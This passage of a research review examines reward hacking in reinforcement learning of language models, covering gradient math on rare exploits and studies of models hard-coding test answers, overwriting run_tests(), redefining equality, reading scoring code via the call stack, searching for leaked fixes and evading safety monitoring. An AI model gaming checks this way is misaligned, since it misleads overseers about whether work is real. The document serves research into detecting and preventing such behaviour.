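p_h (r_h − r̄) − Σ p_a² (r_a − r̄)

with the sum running over all outputs, including the hack.

In a simplified example, a model has only three possible outputs: a hack with probability 0.001, an honest solution, and a failure. The hack and the honest solution each earn a reward of 1, and the failure earns 0.

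If the honest solution has probability 0.3, the average reward is 0.301. The hack's own term is 0.001 × 0.699, or 0.0007. In the sum, the honest solution contributes +0.063 and failure contributes −0.147, for a total of −0.084. Subtracting this total from the hack's own term gives a growth rate of +0.085, so the hack becomes more likely.

When the honest solution has a probability of 0.8, the hack's own term is only 0.0002. The honest solution now contributes +0.127 and failure contributes −0.032. Subtracting both contributions from the hack's term gives a growth rate of −0.095, so the hack becomes less likely.

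In both cases the hack's own reward makes almost no difference, because the update multiplies it by a probability of 0.001. When the honest solution has a probability of 0.3, the hack gains mainly because the probability lost by failure is spread across the other outputs. At 0.8, the hack declines because the honest solution's gain reduces the probability of every other output. The hack starts to decline when the honest solution reaches about one half, which is also where entropy begins to fall in this kind of example.

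Under the natural policy gradient, which does not multiply by p_a, the hack's growth rate is simply r_h − r̄.

| Probability of the honest solution | Hack's growth rate, ordinary policy gradient | Hack's growth rate, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.085 | +0.699 |
| 0.8 | −0.095 | +0.199 |

Under the natural gradient, the hack becomes more likely in both cases, however rare it is, because it earns more reward than the average output. Wu and colleagues derive a matching result for an idealised update that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. This update multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor. If the rewarded outputs went from 30% of the total probability to 90%, a hack among them would also become three times as likely. The decline of rare rewarded outputs therefore comes from how training approaches its objective rather than from the objective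 itself.

These calculations use exact gradients, which account for every output, whereas a real update uses only the sampled ones. GRPO also differs from both rules in the table because it divides by the standard deviation, clips its updates and usually uses an optimiser that rescales them.

The ordinary gradient can also be used to estimate how far a hack's probability can fall. While the hack is too rare to affect its own logit, the logit of the honest solution rises by exactly as much as the logit of failure falls. The hack's probability then stays proportional to the square root of s(1 − s), where s is the probability of the honest solution. As s rises from 0.3 to 0.99, a hack that starts at a probability of 0.001 falls to about 0.0002.

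The hack's probability falls further if the failures are varied. With failure split evenly among ten different bugs, the hack's probability already falls when s is 0.3. If there are so many different failures that none has a noticeable probability, the hack's probability falls at the same rate as theirs, from 0.001 to about 0.000014. This seventyfold drop could matter a great deal for an exploit that started at 1 in 100,000.

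Hard problems offer much less protection. If honest solutions are rare, they don't displace the exploit, and an exploit that is the only success in a group of 16 receives an advantage of 3.87. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when models trained on easy problems first than under many other orderings. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in the run, when few correct rollouts compete with hacks.

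A policy can take a long time to adopt a rare exploit, even one that earns slightly more reward than honest work. Mei and Osband (2026) studied three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The policy moved towards the second-best action and needed over 7,000 updates to escape. They call this *self-trapping*. Actions worse than the favoured one lower the average reward, so the favoured action keeps a positive advantage, and its high probability lets it gain faster than the best action. If the best action were an exploit and the second-best an honest solution with small flaws, self-trapping would delay the exploit.

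With exact gradients, falling entropy only delays the discovery of a rare exploit. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that following the ordinary gradient eventually leads to the best policy, although the gradient is close to zero when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. The delay can still be impractically long. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems on which it grows exponentially or faster. The proofs also assume a separate logit for every action in every situation, whereas in a language model situations share parameters. Mei and Osband show that their own remedy for self-trapping can fail when parameters are shared in this way.

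### Why did EleutherAI's Qwen models barely learn to hack?

One set of experiments seems to illustrate the limiting claim. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether the program really works. The exploits range from trivial, such as including a particular string in a comment, to difficult, such as altering the inputs from which the checker computes the right answers. Every problem description contains a hint from which a model could work out the exploit.

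EleutherAI mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, an open model family from Alibaba. It varied the number of turns per problem, the mixture of exploits and the training settings. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models learned hacking very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the scores from the flawed and secure checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

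Falling entropy could have caused this, but the write-up gives no entropy measurements, and simpler explanations fit the results at least as well. One is that Qwen 3 models rarely try to cheat under ordinary prompts. Asking them to look for exploits made cheating more likely at the start of training, and the same kind of training then did produce hacking. This shows that rarity mattered, but the exploits could have been too rare from the start, without becoming rarer during training.

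A comparison without reinforcement learning supports this explanation. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The group suspects that Qwen's weak tendency to generalise hacking from one problem to another also explains the slow learning in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs.

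Qwen 3 models do learn to hack in other settings. Deng and colleagues trained the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions in two environments, and hacking came to dominate in both. In one, the model was told that the function run_tests() would evaluate the program but was not shown that function, so it could write its own. Every problem in an environment had the same loophole, so a hack that worked on one problem could work on all the others.

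In djinn, a discovery on one problem helps directly only with problems of the same kind. If the 256 rollouts in the illustration were spread evenly over 26 kinds of exploit, each kind would get about ten rollouts per step. The chance of finding an exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would drop from 72% to about 5%, even if its probability fell at the same rate as before.

Susceptibility also varies within a model family. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so only after supervised fine-tuning. To show that falling entropy protected the djinn models, EleutherAI would have needed to measure each exploit's probability at the start of training and find that it fell before the exploit appeared in any rollout.

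## Which exploits did reasoning models learn in training, and were they rare?

EleutherAI's Qwen models barely learned to hack, but several commercial reasoning models learned to hard-code test answers, tamper with scoring code and search for leaked solutions. These results don't contradict the claim that falling entropy keeps models from finding rare exploits, because the best-documented exploits were probably common from the start of training.

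### Special-casing in Claude

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the problem. Most often, the code simply returned the expected values. In other cases, the model changed the tests to match its code's output. Anthropic attributed this *special-casing* to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

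The model usually tried several general solutions first. It added special cases after repeated failures, particularly when the tests contradicted each other or an edge case did not fit a general solution. It often labelled them with a comment such as "special case for test XYZ".

User testing missed the behaviour, which was infrequent in normal use. Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and the company reduced it before release but did not eliminate it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company did not detect the model's tendency to hack until late in training.

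Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares those models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One evaluation used difficult coding problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to hack. Another used tasks with no honest solution, for example because one of the task's tests had a bug. Anthropic also tracked hacking in two of its *training environments*, which combine tasks with the tools and scoring code used to train a model.

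| Hack rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone problems, judged by classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hack-prone problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 47% | 45% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

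Anthropic reports that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. It chose the hack-prone problems because the older model had failed on them, so results on those problems may exaggerate the improvement. But rates also fell on the impossible tasks and in both training environments.

One impossible task asked for a function that computes integrals. Its fourth test expected 0.152621, although the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed the fourth test, and then hard-coded the answers to all four. When the prompt told it not to hard-code, it still added a special case for the faulty test. Opus 4 also added a special case under the ordinary prompt, but when told not to hard-code, it reported the error instead.

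Opus 4 sometimes used more elaborate exploits. In one task, its program inspected the call stack, which lists the functions currently running, to detect when a particular test was running and raise the error that the test checked for.

While training these models, Anthropic improved its monitoring, closed loopholes in its environments and made the instructions more consistent with the reward. Any of these changes could explain the lower rates, regardless of how entropy changed.

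### Tampering with scoring code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more ingenious exploits. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, concentrates on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write fast code to run on a graphics processor. Its program searched the call stack for the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scoring program needed to measure the running time, so the code seemed almost instantaneous.

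On another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with the correct answer would succeed. On a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

Hack rates varied widely by task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests this is because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

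On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a task with a hacking rate of almost 100%. The model must speed up a fine-tuning script while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same, and it can cheat by copying the existing weights and skipping the training.

o3 earned no reward in these tests. METR infers that the model had learned to cheat in training environments that resembled them. In many runs on a programming-contest task, the model tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because earlier training might have instilled the habit.

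### Exploit rates across models

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence of training's effect. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a customer-service model could raise its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, a model had to write a program for a set of test cases that included an incorrect one.

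The researchers compared four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning used exploits more often, by 32% to 170%. On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. Greater ability explains part of the rise, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tests to exploit them.

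Gui tested whether coding models look for a leaked solution even when there is none. Developers often build training tasks from real software projects by restoring the code to its state before a known fix. If they do this carelessly, the fix remains in the project's version history. Gui removed all later history, blocked network access and gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects.

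Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which inspected installed packages on one task, but Gui considers this a reasonable part of that task. The others searched the version history first, then the version-control system's internal storage, and then the rest of the file system. They did this on all but two tasks, which were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

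Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since the searches could not succeed in Gui's set-up, but Gui inferred it from the models' behaviour rather than from records of their training.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. Cheating included searching the internet for existing solutions and attacking systems outside the task.

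### Can learning one exploit make others more likely?

Anthropic has also described hacking during its own training runs. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

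In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

To study the effects of such environments, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its real environments. In each, either a model had hacked the reward during an earlier training run or a review had found that hacking was possible. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in new ways in simulations. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The study found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

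Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the original model, whose behaviour was less severe. This suggests that learning some exploits can make a model more willing to use others.

That possibility weakens the limiting claim. Learning related exploits may make a model much more likely to use an exploit that was initially rare, so it could become likely to use one that had never appeared in a rollout. The study is weaker evidence on how models first discover exploits, because Anthropic chose environments it already knew were hackable.

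In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied whether reinforcement learning causes a more general change in models, teaching them to pursue the grader's approval instead of the intended goal. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

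The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to make them believe that the grader rewards behavior that conflicts with what users or developers want, then measured how often the models followed each. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training.

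A reward-seeking model can read the scoring code, look for a weakness and work out an exploit within a single rollout, so it does not have to come across one by chance. Falling entropy would then offer less protection, since a model that always looks for weaknesses could find a different exploit on each new task. To confirm this, researchers would have to track entropy, reward-seeking and new exploits in the same run.

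### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for current models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. It defines hacking broadly. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

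In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. Gray Swan's figures can't answer that question because they compare different companies' models at one date, which doesn't show a trend.

Evidence that reward hacking has declined is mixed. Hack rates fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer search for leaked fixes as earlier ones did. In the UK institute's tests, however, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

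A model may have a low rate of reward hacking at release even if it found many exploits in training, because the developer may have repaired environments, returned to an earlier checkpoint, or trained the model against cheating. Anthropic reports that adding environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking.

### Were these exploits rare?

Hard-coding an expected value is a common shortcut. Programmers often use fixed values as placeholders or add exceptions for awkward cases, so a language model will have been trained on many examples before reinforcement learning begins.

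The results from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also suggest that many exploits were already common. A 170% increase means the later model's exploit rate was 2.7 times the earlier model's, so if the later model used exploits in 27% of attempts, for example, the earlier one would have done so in 10%. These are averages over several tests, though, so some individual exploits could have started out much rarer.

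*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined programs from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Every program in this data had passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of these programs that differed from the reference solution, and 19.4% of them gave different results from the reference on cases that the task described.

Many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model reviewed the differences and judged that 6.9% of the 873 programs were wrong solutions that the tests had accepted. A second model also reviewed them, and 10.5% of the programs were judged wrong by at least one of the two models. No person checked these judgments. In another training set, the first model judged 5.4% of 485 programs to be wrong.

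Not all of these programs were exploits. One recognised the random seeds in the test and returned answers from a table, which is clearly an exploit. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which could have been a mistake.

Even so, exploits could be far more common than one in 10,000. Suppose only a tenth of the wrong solutions are exploits and only a tenth of all rollouts pass the tests. With Rajan's figure of 6.9%, about 7 in 10,000 rollouts would then contain a successful exploit. A run with 256 rollouts per step would sample one about every six steps. If the probability of an exploit halved every 35 steps, as in the earlier illustration, the run would still have a more than 99.9% chance of sampling one.

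Rajan also asked models to write incorrect programs that would pass the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. On 22.4% of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Counting only differences that affected a case the task described, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%.

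These figures measure how many loopholes a model can find when it looks for them, not how often it would use them unprompted. They also show that the number depends on the model, so a stronger model may easily find an exploit that is too rare for a weak one to find.

An average rate can also make an exploit seem rarer than it is on hard tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually resorted to special-casing after repeated failures. Suppose a model special-cases in 2% of rollouts on the hardest twentieth of its tasks and never on the others. The average rate is 0.1%, but a group of 16 rollouts on a hard task has a 28% chance of including at least one that special-cases. If all the honest attempts in that group fail, only the special-cased rollouts can have a positive advantage.

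It is harder to say whether the elaborate exploits were rare. Redefining equality takes several coordinated steps, which a model would seldom write by chance. Inspecting the call stack also seems unusual, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 both did it, and so did Claude Sonnet 4 when Rajan asked for incorrect programs. All these models had already been through reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their behavior how common the exploit was before it.

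The models may have known the trick from the start or worked it out after learning to look for weaknesses in general. Neither explanation requires training to have found a rare exploit by chance. To refute the limiting claim directly, researchers would have to show that a policy sampled a rare exploit after its entropy collapsed and that training then made the exploit common.

### What the public evidence leaves out

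Labs rarely publish entropy curves for their commercial models, and Anthropic's accounts of special-casing in Claude include none. So it is unclear whether special-casing spread before entropy fell, while it was falling, or in a run where entropy never collapsed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after training, so they could not tell whether exploit rates rose suddenly or gradually.

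Published cases are also a biased sample because they include only exploits that a model found and somebody noticed, whereas under the limiting claim some exploits will never appear. When METR applied two detection methods to the same set of runs, each missed hacks that the other caught.

Some of Rajan's results allow a rough comparison of how many loopholes exist and how often models use them. Deliberate attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. A language model judged only 12 of the 1,344 passing model solutions on the benchmark's public leaderboard to be wrong. But a model may leave a loophole unused because it can solve the task honestly, so this low rate is not evidence that entropy collapse prevented cheating. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting an exploit with a known base rate and recording whether the model learns it in training.

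## In controlled experiments, how rare can an exploit be and still take over?

Among controlled experiments that report a base rate, the rarest exploit to take over initially appeared in about 1 in 1,100 responses. A set of exploits about eight times rarer failed to take over in 300 training steps, but falling entropy is probably not the reason. Rarity, the learning rate, and how often honest work earns the reward all matter in these experiments.

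### Rewarding a secret word

Prime Intellect planted an exploit by secretly rewarding a word. It trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was

reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

The visible part scores how well a response meets the requirements in the prompt. The hidden part is 1 if the response contains the secret word and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the hidden part counts. The prompt never mentions this bonus, so the model can learn about it only by happening to use the word.

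To compare base rates, the company asked for a story about an ancient forest and ran a separate experiment for each of six words.

| Secret word | Base rate | Steps until half of responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to spread. On this view, training will amplify any word with a nonzero probability, and a low base rate only slows its spread.

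### Is any exploit too rare?

The experiment shows that a small model can adopt a word within 50 steps when fewer than one response in 200 contains it at the start, but it doesn't support the general conclusion. All six base rates correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 stories. At 95% confidence, that count is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. The counts for "copper" and "ocean" would be two and three, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

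If the true base rate of "Tuesday" was 1 in 640, the word was too common to test whether a model can miss an exploit. With 128 responses per step, the model would write it about once every five steps, or 20 times in the 100-step run, even if training never made it more likely. For the model to have an even chance of never using the word during the run, the base rate would have to be about 1 in 18,000.

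The set-up also made the word easy to learn. Every story that contained it earned the bonus, and all the stories answered the same request. The request didn't include the formatting rules that the company used in its other experiments, so the bonus had little or no competition. By contrast, a coding exploit often takes several correct steps and may work on only some of the problems.

Rare words also spread more slowly than their late start would explain. The odds that a story contained "midnight" grew by an average of 26% per step until half of the stories contained it. For "Tuesday", the odds grew by less than 7% per step. If "Tuesday" had spread as fast as "midnight", it would have reached half of the stories in about 28 steps.

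The word's meaning may explain part of this. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", which doesn't fit as easily, the model began to write different stories. The share that contained "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Two exploits with the same base rate can therefore spread at different speeds if one requires more changes to the rest of the output.

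### Overwriting the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a more realistic exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. As in one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the model could write its own run_tests() function, which replaced the real one. Some of the model's versions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the simplest examples.

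In an earlier version of this experiment, the same researchers found that the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses (about 1 in 1,100) before training. Since an attempt can fail, the rate of successful hacks may have been lower.

The model began to exploit the loophole regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. At the end of the 200-step run, it hacked in about 79% of responses on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked, so the hacking came from the reward and not from confusion about the prompt.

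Each step used 256 rollouts, so a base rate of 0.09% gives an average of 0.23 attempts per step. There is a 90% chance that the first attempt came within ten steps. The model therefore probably found the exploit early and spent most of the 80 to 100 steps learning to use it more often.

When the researchers added monitors that penalised or removed suspected hacks, most runs either did not hack at all or reached hack rates of 40 to 60%. For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. In all ten runs on the standard problems without a monitor, the model came to produce more hacks than correct solutions.

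### Can correct solutions hold an exploit down?

Wong and colleagues also built easier problem sets of the same size. Before training, the model's success rate was 20% on the standard set and 49% on the easiest one. Hacking took over in only 60% of the unmonitored runs on the easiest set. Across their experiments, hacking also began about 70 steps later on that set than on the standard one. To check whether hacking was only delayed, they extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps, and the hack rate hardly changed.

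The clean runs probably did sample the exploit. If its base rate on the easier problems was also 0.09%, and its probability halved every 35 steps, as in the earlier illustration, it would still have appeared about 11 times. Correct solutions can apparently suppress an exploit even after the model has found it, a possibility the limiting claim leaves out.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model against judges that accept some degenerate answers. They compared hard mathematics problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took over on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

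Some exploits on the easy problems did not spread, even though they should have earned as many as nine rewards per step at the start. Each reward had less effect on easy problems because many other rollouts also earned one. An accepted exploit had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on hard ones. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

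Prime Intellect found that tasks could be too easy as well as too hard. The secret word in these experiments was "silver", and the prompts had requirements such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Response must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
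| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

When all the responses in a group earn the same visible reward, whether zero or full marks, their scores differ only by the bonus for the secret word. Under GRPO, a tiny bonus would then have as much effect as a large one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. If one response in a group of eight contained the word, its advantage would be 2.65 whether the bonus was 0.5 or 0.05.

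An extra rule could therefore backfire. Prime Intellect told the model to avoid the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The rule made the visible reward harder to improve, and the model turned to the secret word more readily than it did without the rule.

Easy tasks reduced hacking in one set of experiments and sped it up in the other, partly because "easy" meant different things. Wong and colleagues' model initially succeeded about half the time on the easiest set, while Prime Intellect's model met its easiest requirement every time.

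The rewards also differed. A program that overwrites the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so the model gains nothing by hacking a problem it reliably solves. A secret word, however, earns a bonus even when the response is already perfect. Easy problems should therefore protect better against exploits that replace a solution than against habits that a judge rewards in addition to good work.

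### How many rewards does a takeover need?

Lyu and colleagues predict which exploit will take over first from its *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start of training:

exposure = N × p × a

Exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the exploit's base rate and a is the share of answers using the exploit that the judge accepts. In one run, 2.13% of responses claimed without support that their answer was correct, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposure was 3.3.

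When none were planted, the 14 kinds of exploit were so rare that their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all of them. None took over within 300 steps.

The researchers then made the exploits more common by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by exploits. An exploit took over in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these models, and the first to take over was always the one with the highest exposure. In 5 of the 12 runs, that exploit was neither the most common nor the one the judge accepted most often. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took over.

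Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The fitted relation is

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

which gives a step of about 138 for an exposure of 2 and about 67 for an exposure of 4. Exploits that took over had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. Extended to an exposure of 0.03, the relation puts onset at about step 10,000, roughly 35 times the length of these runs. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and assumes that the exploit's probability does not fall in the meantime. Planted exploits did fade when the judge rejected them.

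The threshold of 1.92 is not a general limit, as a comparison with the other experiments makes clear.

| Exploit | Base rate | Expected rollouts with the exploit per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "Tuesday" | About 1 in 640 | 0.20 | 47.7% of responses at step 100 |
| Overwriting the tests | About 1 in 1,100 | 0.23 | Regular hacking after 80 to 100 steps |
| Degenerate answers, not planted | About 1 in 9,200 for all 14 kinds | 0.03 | No takeover in 300 steps |

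One likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lyu and colleagues used 0.000001, the earlier version of the experiments on overwriting tests used 0.00007, and Prime Intellect used 0.0001. Learning rates are not strictly comparable across training methods, but a 70- to 100-fold gap is large enough to matter. A model that learns more from each reward needs fewer rewards to pick up an exploit, so a rarer exploit can spread within the same number of steps.

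The unplanted degenerate answers are the only exploits in the table rare enough for falling entropy to make much difference, and the results do not show that it did. In one of these runs, the model gave 5 such answers in 76,800 responses. At the base rate, it would have given about 8, so the difference could easily be chance. Entropy may not have collapsed, because Lyu and colleagues set the upper clipping limit at 1.28, and in the runs by Jin and colleagues, raising the limit to that value made entropy rise. A low base rate and small updates are enough to explain the result.

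A better judge also reduces exposure. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, as a possible judge. It accepted one degenerate answer on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and it never accepted the others. Even with planted exploits, the exposure would have stayed below 0.17, so they did not train against it.

Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect if its data contains hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, hacks in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples were enough to bring hacking back during reinforcement learning. After both stages, the 7-billion-parameter model's hack rate peaked at about 96%. A developer who relies on an exploit being rare would need to remeasure its base rate after each training stage.

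### Why identical runs differ

Which rollouts appear first depends on chance, so a single run can be misleading. To study this variation, Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs for *SimHack*, with more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 runs the model could overwrite run_tests(), and in the other 20 the prompt showed the example tests. The runs used 33 recipes that differed in model, problem order, number of rollouts, learning rate and other settings.

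Onset here means the point at which the hack rate reaches one half. It varied substantially even between runs with the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues treat it as a distribution. They ran eight recipes ten times each, and for each recipe used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 24% on average.

One of the eight recipes, with a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, had an error of exactly zero. A run that never reaches the threshold counts as reaching it at the last step, so hacking probably never became dominant under that recipe. The other seven recipes had an average error of 27%.

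Prime Intellect gives a single onset for each condition. With this much variation, the gap between 47 and 51 steps in its table of visible rewards means little. The same caution applies to its finding that a prompt telling the model not to write about metals made the onset of "silver" earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the onset moved less, from step 66 to step 53.

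A rare exploit can overtake a more common one, and a higher base rate does not guarantee an earlier onset. In the experiment with visible tests, many of the programs that passed only the examples were honest attempts with mistakes. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it came to dominate. A likely reason is that a particular mistake passes the examples on only a few problems, while hard-coding works wherever the examples are visible.

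SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset without training the target model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts for the recipe's next problems and compares their rewards within each group, much as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, since hacking can spread between problems. Deng and colleagues estimated the strength of these effects from ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated each recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model 100 times to get a distribution of onsets. The predicted medians were off by 11% on average, less than half the error of a prediction from five real runs.

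They used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training on the same problems, onset came 97% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

They found that hacking began early when easy problems came first. This is compatible with the lower hack rates Wong and colleagues found on easier sets, because an easier set contains fewer hard problems, while reordering a set doesn't change how many it has.

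SimHack cannot settle the limiting claim, because it does not model token entropy. It also replaces any measured probability of zero with a small positive number, so every exploit in the simulation remains possible.

### Exploits that take over early and late

Some exploits take over only after hundreds of training steps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following exercises. A language model scored each response against a written list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself.

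The researchers place onset at the step where the average bonus passes a threshold and the habit appears in at least 15 to 30% of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
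| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

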